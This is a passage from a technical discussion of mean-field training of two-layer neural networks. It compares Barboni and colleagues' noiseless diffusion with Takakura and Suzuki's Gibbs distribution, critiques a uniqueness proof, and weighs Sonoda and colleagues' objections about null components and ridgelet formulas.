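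The paper's simulations with 1,000 units show bends between training inputs, sometimes more of them than the data require. But two of its three opening examples use neither a penalty nor noise, so they illustrate the shape of the solution without testing the Gibbs distribution.

### The same training without noise

Barboni and colleagues also keep the output weights at their optimum but add no noise. As described earlier, the hidden-weight distribution μ then approaches μ̄ = |ν|/‖ν‖, where ν produces the target. Its motion is nevertheless a kind of diffusion. With u = μ/μ̄ and a vanishing penalty, it follows

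∂μ/∂t = 2‖ν‖² div( μ̄ u⁻² ∇u ).

This equation evens out the ratio u, rather than the density μ as added noise does, so the units spread until their density matches μ̄. The factor u⁻² makes them spread fastest where there are too few units. Barboni and colleagues call the equation an ultra-fast diffusion and show that, under regularity conditions, it converges exponentially fast.

Takakura and Suzuki's distribution has a different form, in which log λ grows with γ², but the two distributions agree at low temperature if the hidden weights have no penalty. In that case, a moderate change in log λ requires a change in γ² of only order τ/β. As τ → 0, |γ| therefore becomes constant wherever there are units, which is equivalent to λ being proportional to |ν|.

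Barboni and colleagues get uniqueness by assuming there are no null elements. They also state that the optimal hidden-weight distribution is unique for general data, but their proof treats powers of the total variation norm as strictly convex. These powers are not strictly convex, because two positive measures of equal mass have the same norm as their average. The cosine example, which has four interchangeable positions, is a counterexample to their statement. Entropy makes the minimiser unique without any assumption about the null space.

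### The null component

This bears on a dispute between the two theories. Sonoda and colleagues object that mean-field theory does not account for the null component of the parameters. In the ridge-regression paper, they add that mean-field theories have not given an explicit expression like the ridgelet transform.

The first objection holds for training without a penalty. For example, if the hidden weights are frozen, training never changes the null component of the starting coefficients.

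The objection that Sonoda and colleagues raised in 2021 fails when training uses noise and an L2 penalty, because F then has only one minimiser. Chizat reports that Mei, Montanari and Nguyen had already proved weak convergence to this minimiser in 2018, so the objection was too broad when it was made. The 2022 results add a convergence rate.

The minimiser also has no null component in the sense of ridge regression. Since γ = r/β, the coefficient function is orthogonal under λ to everything that S_λ maps to zero, by the same argument as for fixed hidden weights. For tanh units, for example, γ(−a, −b) = −γ(a, b), which rules out pairs of units that cancel because their output weights are equal. Noise scatters individual output weights around γ with variance τ/β, but this averages out across units. At width 10,000 with τ = 0.01 and β = 0.1, it changes the output by about 0.003 for units of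 size 1.

The second objection stands, because the formula R[pf/(β + p)] needs only the target, the input density and β, whereas the Gibbs condition generally has to be solved numerically. The ridgelet formula is explicit because its λ is fixed and evenly spread, while λ in the Gibbs condition depends on γ. For ridge-solved output weights and hidden weights confined to a large bounded region, the two answers agree at high temperature but differ as the temperature falls and the units move towards the peaks of |γ|.
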